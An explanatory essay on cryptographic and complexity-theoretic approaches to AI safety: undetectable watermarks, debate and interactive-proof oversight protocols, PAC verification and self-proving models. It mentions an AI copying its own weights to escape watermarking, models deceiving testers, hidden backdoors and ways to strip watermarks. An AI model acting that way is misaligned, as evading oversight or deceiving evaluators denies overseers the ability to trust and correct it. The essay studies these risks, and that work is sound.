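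### What the cryptographers added

Aaronson's scheme has a weakness that shows over many responses. The same run of five tokens always produces the same $r$, so if two responses reach the same five tokens with the same probabilities for the next token, the software makes the same choice in both. A user who asked one question a hundred times would notice that the answers varied too little. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, though this would weaken the signal. Christ and colleagues understood his guarantee to hold only while no two responses share a stretch of text longer than a certain length.

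They wanted a guarantee without that condition, so they began with a definition. Let $D$ be any efficient algorithm that is trying to spot the watermark. It can send prompts to two machines as often as it likes, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. The first machine is always the original model. The second is either the original model again or the watermarked version, Wat. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such $D$, the gap

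$$\left|\Pr[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Model}}=1]-\Pr[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Wat}}=1]\right|$$

is negligible. This is computational indistinguishability again, with conversations in place of printouts. It also settles the question of quality. If the watermark made the writing noticeably worse, that would be a way to tell the two machines apart, so an undetectable watermark can't do so.

To meet the definition, they had to make sure that the pseudorandom function never receives the same input twice. They begin every response with truly random draws and add up how surprising the tokens are. A token with probability $p$ adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so an even choice between two options adds one bit. Once the total reaches a set threshold (say 128 bits), the opening of the response is almost certainly unique and can serve as a label. For each token after that, the software feeds the function this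 label and the token's position. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible opening and checks whether the rest of the text scores suspiciously high.

A predictable answer never reaches the entropy threshold, so it is not watermarked. Christ and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. If a scheme marked responses with little entropy, an observer could ask the same question many times and notice that the answers appeared with the wrong frequencies.

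The scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, the same assumption used for the black-box backdoor. Some hardness assumption is provably necessary, because an observer with unlimited time could collect enough responses and test every possible key. A watermark can therefore stay hidden over unlimited use only from observers with limited computing power, which makes this a cryptography problem.

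The detector in "Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" needs an unbroken stretch of the original response, and the paper lists as an open problem whether detection could work from scattered pieces. In February 2024, Christ and Gunn showed that it could when the edits are random, using pseudorandom codes. These are error-correcting codes whose codewords look like random noise without the key, but which the keyholder can recognise even after part of them has been corrupted. Their paper presents watermarking as the main application, though the codes can also hide secret messages in ordinary-looking text. By then, watermarking was developing much like any other topic in cryptography, with each paper taking up a question left open by the last.

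### Who uses watermarks now

OpenAI never shipped Aaronson's scheme. In 2022 he hoped to see it in future releases, and the following spring the company was still weighing the pros and cons. According to Aaronson, one of its worries was that customers would hate it and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind deployed a text watermark in Gemini as part of SynthID, and Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) notes that Google published the method in October 2024. Aaronson considers the method extremely similar to his own. He also complains that Google restricts access to the detector too tightly, which makes the detector of little use to the professors who keep asking him for help.

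In 2026 the EU's AI Act changed the incentives by requiring companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. In August, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and begun watermarking. Anthropic's watermark is based on SynthID, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The entropy limit still applies. Anthropic warns that detection may fail on short or factual passages, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*.

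OpenAI followed on October 5 with a watermark called textGrain. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported that it would reach ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Businesses elsewhere that build on OpenAI's models could choose to turn it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first. It isn't clear how much textGrain draws on the scheme Aaronson designed at OpenAI four years earlier. Translating or paraphrasing a text can remove such watermarks, and OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to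 17% after 25% of words change*.

### Is watermarking beside the point?

Aaronson's alignment colleagues objected that term papers are not the danger, which seems right as a criticism of the watermarks that companies now use. The company's software adds these watermarks as it chooses each token, and the model itself is unchanged. If an AI copied its own weights to another computer and ran under ordinary software, its output would carry no watermark. A watermark hidden in the weights would be copied too, so Aaronson's question about downloadable models is closer to his colleagues' concerns than his original scheme is. But knowing that an AI wrote something still doesn't reveal whether the AI is pursuing the right goals.

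Aaronson's defence rests on the more general question of whether an AI's outputs can always be recognisable. Christ and colleagues gave a discouraging partial answer. They proved that a user who can dictate how a response begins can remove any undetectable watermark by requesting one token at a time. At 2023 prices, however, this would have raised the cost of generating 8,000 tokens with GPT-4 from $0.48 to about $960.

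Aaronson would now like to watermark the underlying ideas instead of the words, so that the watermark survives translation. Nobody has satisfactorily defined such a watermark, and he isn't sure people would want it, since it might tie a model to a single recognisable way of writing. He told AXRP that he could spend five or ten years on watermarking alone without fully solving it.

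## Where did the theory of checking an untrusted, more powerful machine come from?

Cryptographers and complexity theorists developed most of this theory between the early 1980s and the early 2010s, for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI turned part of it into a proposal for training safe AI. Since then, one group has developed the idea for alignment, while another, mostly academic, has applied the same theory to machine learning in general.

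### Proofs that work by questioning

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that a reader can check alone. Interactive proofs, introduced in 1985, also let the reader ask questions and flip coins. Suppose a friend claims that two wines taste different, and you can't tell them apart. You flip a coin in secret to choose one of the wines, pour it and ask which it is. If the wines are identical, your friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If your friend gets all 20 right, you have good reason to believe the claim, even though you can't taste the difference yourself.

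Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to measure how much knowledge a proof gives away beyond the truth of the statement. This led them to zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that the statement is true, so people can prove they know a password without revealing it. Babai was studying groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and found that random questions could replace some unproved assumptions about them. This work assumed an all-powerful prover as an idealisation, and nobody was proposing to build one.

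Theorists then wanted to know how much a weak verifier could check in this way. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, showed that it could check exactly the problems in PSPACE, a surprisingly large class that includes working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly. Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan that turns logic into algebra. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x and y" becomes $xy$, and "x or y" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These polynomials also have values at numbers other than 0 and 1, which gives the verifier many more points at which to test the prover's claims. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree on at most 100 points. If the prover sends a false polynomial and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a billion, the verifier will miss the error with a probability of at most one in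 10 million.

Shamir's honest prover may need exponential time, which is too long for any real computer. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed interactive proofs "for muggles", meaning provers without magical powers. They had in mind a customer who pays to have a long calculation run on a more powerful computer and wants to check the result without redoing it. For calculations that split well into parallel parts, they proved that the prover needs only polynomial time and the customer needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Theorists call such proofs doubly efficient. A related method, which Joe Kilian and Micali developed in the 1990s, is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power. As Chen and colleagues note, its descendants are already widely used, for instance in private cryptocurrency payments.

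### Two provers who disagree

A customer who can hire two providers has a simpler option, which is to have them compete. The theory behind this goes back to 1981, when Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied computations that work like a game, with one player trying to make the answer yes and the other trying to make it no. They wanted to know how much power this adds to a computer, and showed that games with polynomially many moves can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Kilian used algebra to shorten the games. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Rothblum later applied competing provers to delegation, where a client hires several servers and knows only that at least one is honest.

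An example shows how their method settles a dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob run the same program of $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 steps and agree on the starting state, but report different results. Alice made a mistake at step 700,000. The referee doesn't know who made a mistake or where, and lacks the computing power to run the program.

1. The referee asks both for the state of the program after step 524,288, the midpoint. They agree, so the dispute must be about the second half.
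2. The referee asks about step 786,432. They disagree, so the dispute starts somewhere between these two steps.
3. The referee asks about step 655,360. They agree, which leaves a stretch of 131,072 steps.

Each question halves the disputed stretch. After 20 questions, only step 700,000 remains, and Alice and Bob agree on the state before it but not the state after it. The referee runs that one step and finds Alice is wrong. If the program uses a lot of memory, Alice and Bob can send a short cryptographic fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself.

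Without Bob, the referee would have to guess which half contained the mistake, and the chance of guessing right 20 times is one in 1,048,576. Bob also has to be honest and have done the work, because if he gives the same wrong answer as Alice, there is no dispute to settle.

### Debate as a way to train AI

In *AI safety via debate*, a person judges which of two AI systems gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. You don't have to compare everything about the two places, because good debaters will lead you to the one point that decides the matter.

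For the theorem, Irving, Christiano and Amodei replaced the person with any polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that reads the debate and answers 1 or 0. Alice can win on question $q$ if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

If Alice makes one statement and Bob none, the problems the judge can decide are those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With polynomially many statements, the judge can decide those in PSPACE. The proof is two sentences long and relies on a theorem from Michael Sipser's textbook, so the mathematics essentially dates from 1981. The proposal to use a human judge and train AI systems as the players was new.

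The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The proposal also relies on the unproven claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the only experiment, two agents revealed pixels of handwritten digits to a weak image classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results are encouraging, but debaters can mislead a judge with written arguments in ways they can't with pixels.

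Debate is the main counterexample to the idea that relevant theory arose outside the safety community. The safety community started this line of work, but it relied heavily on people trained in theory departments. Christiano, one of debate's inventors, did his doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and had published on quantum money with Aaronson. Irving's doctorate was in computer simulation of physical objects, and Amodei's was in physics. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who also did his doctorate in theory at Berkeley, and Georgios Piliouras, who had worked on algorithmic game theory, joined Irving for the 2023 sequel.

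Shamir had already shown that a single prover is enough for PSPACE, but his method can't handle a human judge because it turns the whole computation into polynomials. You can ask a lawyer whether a clause is fair, but the algebra would also require her verdict at points that don't correspond to any clause. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites results from 1994 showing that IP = PSPACE is false for some computations that consult a black box. Halving still works because the referee checks only one step, and that step can be a question to a person.

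### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theorem allowed the honest debater to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras repaired this in 2023. In their protocols the honest debater needs only polynomial time and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. They proved three main results about a task that takes $T$ steps, some of which are questions for a human:

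- **Halving.** If the task uses $S$ units of memory, the debaters need time roughly $T\log T$, the verifier needs roughly $S\log T$, and a person answers a fixed number of questions however large $T$ is.
- **Cross-examination.** Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one wrong step, and the verifier checks that step. The verifier's time no longer depends on $S$.
- **Unreliable judges.** People's answers can vary at random, provided that small changes in their probabilities have a limited effect on the outcome.

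Cross-examination came from OpenAI's work on debate in late 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe that work in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the conversation so far. The copy doesn't know which answer would be convenient, so it has trouble keeping a false story consistent.

The result on unreliable judges is the most realistic of the three. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of its methods. She must estimate the probability that a person would call the study clearly flawed, say 75%. If Bob challenges her estimate, human raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed.

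Over a million steps, tiny errors in such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgements grows like $K^2$, so debate saves effort only when $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$. A constant number of judgements can also be large. With the protocol's printed constants, the verifier would need about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step even when $K$ is 1. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors presumably chose these constants to simplify the proof, and they note that a version they checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different ones.

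The more serious limitation is that Alice must be able to write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check. For a large piece of software, she would have to document why every part works. The 2018 version let her explain only the parts that Bob questioned, but it had a different flaw.

### Arguments too hard to refute

The flaw turned up in experiments, and in 2020 Elizabeth Barnes described it as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, which would take far too long. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right,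 and she can divide that range in the same way. In the earlier example, halving worked because Bob had run the program himself and knew the right state at every midpoint.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed Bob's job from finding the false claim to estimating the probability that each claim is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. If there are ten ranges and neither debater can find the factor, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has no reliable way to show that any of his estimates is badly wrong, so she earns very little.

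This makes an honest Alice's task harder. Bob could lower his estimates for many true claims by a little, so that no single error is worth much but together they sink her argument. The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of changing from true to false or back,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\epsilon.$$

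Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. If you overturn 100 of the 400 at random, each has a 25% chance of changing and the majority always disappears, so $\rho$ is 4. If you overturn one step at random in a proof with ten essential steps, each has a 10% chance of changing and the proof always fails, so $\rho$ is 10. Stability favours conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence over those that depend on a long chain of reasoning.

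The main theorem has two halves. If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can earn an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, where $d$ is the number of levels in the debate. And for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who limits her average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

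where Bob can make $\eta$ smaller by using more computing power. The limit on Alice's reward doesn't require stability. If she has only an unstable argument, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it won't reward her for false ones. A second theorem concludes that if the debaters reach the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers almost all questions correctly.

With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a Bob who challenged claims at random would catch a hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If $\rho$ is 4, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after roughly 1,000. But the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10, so the theorem has to treat $q$ as a small constant. The procedure that constructs Bob in the proof also needs to know the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way.

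An earlier published version of the argument defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the revised version, dated July 2026. The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, a tool from outside alignment that concerns predictions an observer can't tell apart from the true probabilities. Its inventors include Rothblum and Michael Kim, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper.

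In the same month, Chen, Kalai and Xi returned to a single prover. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of which tells the truth. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan had proved in 2025 that a single prover can't handle every task that involves human judgement. If the outcome depends on every one of a million human answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the outcome would stay the same if a small share of the answers were wrong.

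Suppose that share is 1%. The prover commits to all the answers by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of them, then proves that they lead to the claimed outcome. The verifier picks 200 of them at random and asks a person about each. If more than 1% are false, the chance that all 200 look right is less than $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, and repeating the protocol makes it smaller. The protocol needs robust tasks instead of an honest opponent. According to the paper, it is an open question whether realistic tasks are robust enough. Kalai had co-written the paper on muggles 18 years earlier, so one of the founders of delegation was now working directly on alignment.

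### Checking learned models

Meanwhile, academics had begun to ask what interactive proofs could do for machine learning. In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). A client pays somebody to train a model and wants to know whether the model is nearly as good as it could be. Let $L(h)$ be the share of cases that model $h$ gets wrong, and let $\mathcal H$ be the class of models under consideration. If the prover is honest, the verifier should accept with high probability. Whatever the prover does, the verifier should have only a small chance of accepting a model $h$ unless

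$$L(h)\le\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}L(h')+\varepsilon.$$

The aim is to check this with less or cheaper data than training a model would need. The 2021 paper proved that this is possible for some classes of models, but that for others verification takes almost as much data as learning.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes how many labelled examples this approach needs to measure a model's error to within $\eta$. The client sends the prover about $1/\eta^2$ examples to label. To catch false labels, the client also needs about $1/\eta$ labelled examples of its own, which it hides from the prover. For a precision of 1%, ignoring constant factors, the prover labels 10,000 examples and the client labels 100. The client's labels can still be expensive if each requires a laboratory experiment, as it may for a model that predicts how proteins interact.

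Canetti and colleagues add a second prover, so that the client has to run only one experiment. Each prover might be promoting a rival model, and the client wants to know which is better. Both provers label the examples. If they disagree about any label, the client tests one disputed example and from then on believes the prover who was right. This is much the same idea as debate, but the motive is the cost of laboratory work. The strongest version, which can distinguish between two extremely accurate models, may require exponential work from the provers.

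PAC verification measures a model's average accuracy, but a hospital patient wants to know whether a particular diagnosis is right. Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum addressed this in 2024 with self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification algorithm. For example, a model might answer that 53 is the largest number dividing both 212 and 159, and give the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53, and the verifier can easily check that 53 divides both.

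The guarantee requires the model to prove correct answers only for most inputs from some distribution, since no training method is perfect. But the verifier must reject wrong answers with high probability on every input, even if the model is trying to deceive it. Slides for the MIT course on cryptography and machine learning describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate a collection of successful proofs, or it can try its own proofs and receive a reward when the verifier accepts. The slides note that AI developers already use methods like the second, rewarding a model when a program confirms its answer. Amit and her co-authors tested their methods by training a small language model to find greatest common divisors, a much simpler task than making a diagnosis.

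The citations suggest that the two groups share a tradition but were slow to use each other's recent work. The 2023 debate paper cites Shamir, the work on muggles, and Feige and Kilian, but not PAC verification, which was then two years old. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite self-proving models and refereed delegation, but again leave out PAC verification. The omission is understandable, since a method for measuring average accuracy doesn't help a judge decide a particular question. In the other direction, Canetti and colleagues mention debate only in passing, and the MIT slides list "debate systems" among the established tools of the 1980s tradition.

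By 2026 the overlap was greater. Chen and colleagues discuss both debate and self-proving models. They also rely on interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a small part of the data and only has to reject data that are far from acceptable. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of proof to evaluate models, and cites both PAC verification and self-proving models. Rothblum connects much of this work, having helped invent delegation for muggles, refereed delegation, PAC verification, self-proving models and the tool behind prover-estimator debate.

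### What statement does the verifier check?

When OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson in 2022, it was more excited about this direction than any other. He objects that theorems like Shamir's can't be applied to "this AI will do what I want" until somebody turns that sentence into mathematics, and he suggests that doing so may be 90% of the problem.

The cryptographers' models of verification have this problem too. A self-proving model needs an algorithm that recognises correct answers. Such algorithms exist for common divisors and some computer code, but not for kindness or good advice. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan seem to agree with Aaronson, since their slides list formalising "doing what humans want" as one of the two main difficulties of alignment.

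Debate researchers reply that they don't need to define what people want, because they can ask people. In their theorems, a machine $M$ stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language, and a black box $\mathcal O$ stands for human judgement. The statement to verify is

$$M^{\mathcal O}(x)=1,$$

which means that if somebody followed the instructions for case $x$ and a person answered every question of judgement along the way, the result would be yes. This is a precise statement even though nobody can write down $\mathcal O$. A debate about a contract can establish that a careful lawyer who read every clause would approve it, without anyone defining a good contract.

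This answers the objection well for individual tasks, but the result is only as good as the human answers. The 2023 theorem allows for raters who disagree at random, but it doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake, because a debater who predicts the mistake beats one who tells the truth. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving looks for partial remedies in the design of $M$, such as when to consult people and whether to include counterarguments. The Alignment Project, which funds research on these protocols, lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem and considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way.

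Aaronson's sentence is also about an AI's future behaviour, whereas a debate checks one answer at a time. The 2023 paper proposes to keep running debates after training, without human judges, and to trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. That would protect people only as long as Bob kept objecting to wrong answers, and the theorems don't show that he would do so in situations unlike those he was trained on.

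Even for single tasks, Chen and colleagues' protocols also assume that the verifier has the instructions, though it is too weak to carry them out. If people want an AI to do something they don't know how to do, they may be unable to write the instructions. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could work in that case.

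## What makes a theorist take up one problem and not another?

Shafi Goldwasser says she wants to work on alignment, but in a March 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford she said she would have to define it herself, perhaps in a way that other people wouldn't recognise, because "there are no definitions". Theorists often explain their choice of a problem by calling it natural, meaning that it follows from their field's own definitions and looks worth solving whatever its use. A problem can be extremely important without being natural in this sense.

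### The cryptographers' recipe

Goldwasser told the Oxford audience that cryptography lets people use technology they don't trust as if they trusted it. She described a "cookbook recipe" for achieving this, which she and Vaikuntanathan also teach in their MIT course:

1. Define the task, such as sending a message that only one person can read.
2. Model the adversary. Someone who only listens to messages is weaker than someone who can change them on the way, and both have limited computing time.
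3. Define what would count as a secure solution against that adversary.
4. Build a solution and prove that it meets the definition if some hardness assumption is true, or prove that no solution can.

Goldwasser insists that the adversary be allowed any strategy within its limits, because a defence against one known trick can fail as soon as the attacker tries another. Some defences for image classifiers, for example, work only if the attacker sticks to certain changes to the image, and she sees no reason to expect that.

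Part of the appeal for a researcher is that almost any outcome counts as a result. Breaking a system that has a security proof also solves the hard problem on which the proof relies, and Goldwasser said that this might be even better than having secure encryption. Silvio Micali, quoted in the MIT slides, said, "Either way, science wins." If the goal proves impossible, the options suggested in the slides are to weaken the definition, weaken the adversary or find a new kind of assumption.

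Vaikuntanathan gave a good example of this process at the 2025 Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC). In 2021 Apple introduced NeuralHash, a system that turns a photo on a phone into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints in a database. A cheat might alter a banned photo until its fingerprint no longer matches, or frame somebody with a harmless photo whose fingerprint does match. To rule out both, cryptographers look for a fingerprint function $h$ for which no efficient algorithm can find inputs $x$ and $y$ with

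$$\|h(x)-h(y)\|>\alpha\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{or}\quad\|h(x)-h(y)\|<\beta\,\|x-y\|.$$

Here $\alpha > 1$ limits how far apart the fingerprints of similar inputs can be, and $\beta < 1$ limits how close the fingerprints of different inputs can be.

Simply multiplying the input by a random matrix fails. For example, $h(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\sqrt2\,x_2$ compresses two numbers into one, and two inputs that differ by $\sqrt2$ in the first number and by 1 in the second have exactly the same fingerprint. Simple algebra finds such pairs for large matrices too. But the numbers in a digital photo are whole numbers. If the differences must be whole numbers no larger than 10, the best choice is 7 and 5, which leaves the fingerprints about 0.07 apart. You can find this by trying every option, but inputs with thousands of numbers have far too many options to try.

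Vaikuntanathan and his co-authors conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do much better than the ones they know. He calls the fingerprint question a natural problem. It needs a hardness assumption beyond the field's usual ones, including those about lattices. In his talk, he calls the recent backdoor by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa "a twist" on this question, in which somebody builds the matrix around a secret solution that nobody else can match.

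Backdoors, watermarks and verification suit the methods of cryptographic theory well because each has a clear adversary. A watermark's adversary is a reader who tries to detect it or a user who tries to edit it out. In verification, the adversary is the prover, who may try to get a false claim accepted. For an undetectable backdoor, the adversary is the inspector who checks the model for a client such as a bank, even though the inspector is the honest party.

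Machine learning researchers used to object that they had no adversary. Encrypting a message is pointless if nobody is listening, and people don't train models to defeat an enemy. Goldwasser replied that AI systems are now very attractive targets, and that a system that works against the worst possible adversary should also be safer in ordinary use.

### Problems without a definition

Alignment doesn't get past the first step of the recipe, which is a definition. Near the end of his TCC talk, Vaikuntanathan described several ways to make AI systems misbehave and then said that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". The MIT slides explain part of the difficulty. A formal version of "doing what humans want" would have to remain valid while a model was optimising for it, and as models became more capable. Otherwise a stronger model might satisfy the definition in a way nobody intended.

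The table compares two problems that have a definition and an adversary with two that don't.

| Problem | What counts as success? | Who is the adversary? | Who mostly works on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a backdoor | No efficient inspector can tell the tampered model from an honest one | The inspector | Cryptographers |
| Watermarking text | Without the key, no efficient observer can tell marked text from unmarked | The observer, or a user who edits the text | Cryptographers, after Aaronson |
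| Explaining a network's output | No agreed answer | Nobody in particular | Experimental researchers |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | No agreed answer | Unclear: perhaps chance, perhaps the model | Experimental researchers |

The last two are at least as central to alignment as the first two. Aaronson argues that alignment can be seen as a problem about new situations. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and would never assist with biological weapons. People want to know whether it will keep acting that way after release or was only giving the answers its testers hoped for. Learning theory from the 1980s helps explain why a model that does well on some examples will do well on more examples of the same kind, but few theorems cover examples of a different kind. Aaronson says that many excellent people study this, mainly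 by experiment.

Explanations are also poorly defined. When Aaronson considered the topic in 2022, he first asked what people mean by an explanation of why a network produced an output. He became more interested after Christiano turned a small part of the topic into a precise question about random networks, and he says he likes that this question has an answer.

Goldwasser's Oxford lecture shows a similar preference. She introduced robustness as the problem of future data differing from the training data, with nature as the adversary. But the theorems she then presented were about a malicious trainer who plants a backdoor. She was short of time, so this is weak evidence, but a malicious trainer is easier to model than nature.

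The pattern in the table doesn't show that definitions came first and theorists followed, since cryptographers wrote the definitions in the first two rows themselves. Someone may yet do the same for alignment. When a reader asked Aaronson in 2022 about the computational complexity of aligning one agent with another, he replied that most of the difficulty was in building a framework in which the question made sense, and that the answer would be a whole subfield of computer science. A few people are trying to build one. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, sets up a general framework based on game theory and looks for obstacles that remain even in the best case. Alignment therefore has some definitions, but no agreed one.

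It is also unclear whether alignment has an adversary. In an October 2025 keynote, summarised in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving described two possible worlds. In one, alignment is a security problem, and researchers have to plan for an AI that works against them. In the other, it is more like navigation, and they have to find the kinds of training that reliably lead to good behaviour. The cryptographers' recipe suits the first world much better. In the second, a theorist who assumed the worst case might prove that a method can't be guaranteed to work, even though it works well in practice.

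### How Goldwasser's vocabulary changed

Goldwasser's talks show how alignment became part of a cryptographer's research. The abstract of her 2020 talk, *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI*, covers keeping training data private, verifying models and tracing modified ones. She notes that a success in cryptography or machine learning often gave the other field an example of an impossible task (no program can learn to read a secure code, for instance). She then says that the goals of the two fields are now "aligned", but she means only that they agree, and the abstract doesn't mention AI safety.

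In March 2025 Goldwasser told her Oxford audience that she would work on alignment, although she still built the lecture around privacy, verification and robustness. She finished by quoting a warning that people have been surprisingly passive about the risk of extinction from AI. She seemed unsure about the quotation, but said that safety was important and that "we should work on it". That October, in her abstract for MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025), she offered to show what cryptographic assumptions reveal about the limits and possibilities of AI safety, "if time permits". In February 2026 "Alignment and safety" had its own heading in the first lecture of the MIT course.

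The rise of language models is the obvious reason for the change. Goldwasser said at Oxford that when she gave a version of the talk five or six years earlier, she might not have used her opening slide on the machine learning revolution. Language models also brought a new adversary. The MIT slides introduce alignment by describing malicious users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules. Such a user has a clear goal and limited resources, like an eavesdropper or a forger, and theorists have since proved limits on what safety filters outside a model can achieve. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan still list the other half of the problem, a model whose own objectives differ from people's, as an open difficulty. They seem to have taken up alignment through the problem of malicious users, which best fitted the way cryptographers already study adversaries.

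### How the safety community looked to a theorist

Aaronson has explained his choices more fully than most theorists. Before he joined OpenAI, readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that he would need a technical question, "even just a small one", that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on topics because he felt he should, and had spent his career going from one puzzle to the next. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

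He had once left AI for a similar reason. He studied it for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, and expected machine learning to affect the world sooner than quantum computing would. But he told AXRP that in AI, unlike in quantum computing, he could never make clean mathematical statements that answered the questions he cared about.

Since the mid-2000s, Aaronson had also known people who worried about AI risk. He neither endorsed nor dismissed their view that it was the most important problem in the world, because he thought importance wasn't enough reason to take up a problem. On AXRP he said that a science needs a clear mathematical theory or data, since researchers need something outside themselves that shows them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory long before interesting experiments, while deep learning has huge amounts of data and almost no theory. For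 decades alignment had neither, and people reasoned about what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do. This reminded him of theology, though he said he didn't mean that as an insult. He compared alignment with string theory, whose researchers lack both but have made progress by working on small parts of the problem they can define.

In November 2022, halfway through his first year at OpenAI, Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, responded to the charge that alignment is a modern religion. If it is one, he joked, it is now large enough to have a Reform branch as well as an Orthodox one. He associated the Orthodox branch with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the 2000s, and counted himself in the Reform branch, along with many safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences, and two of them help to explain why theorists had kept away:

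- The Orthodox have little interest in safety research on existing systems, because they think the dangers of these systems are trivial compared with what is coming. Reformers see such research as one of the few ways to find out which ideas work.
- The Orthodox reject the norms of mainstream science as too slow for the emergency. Reformers want mainstream scientists to join them.

Reformers also worry at least as much about people misusing AI as about an AI with its own goals, which makes watermarking a more reasonable project. Boaz Barak, another theorist, and Ben Edelman happened to publish an essay with an outlook similar to Aaronson's at about the same time. In slides for a talk also called *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), Aaronson advised people to start wherever they could make progress, whatever their worry, and listed backdoors and watermarks among the topics.

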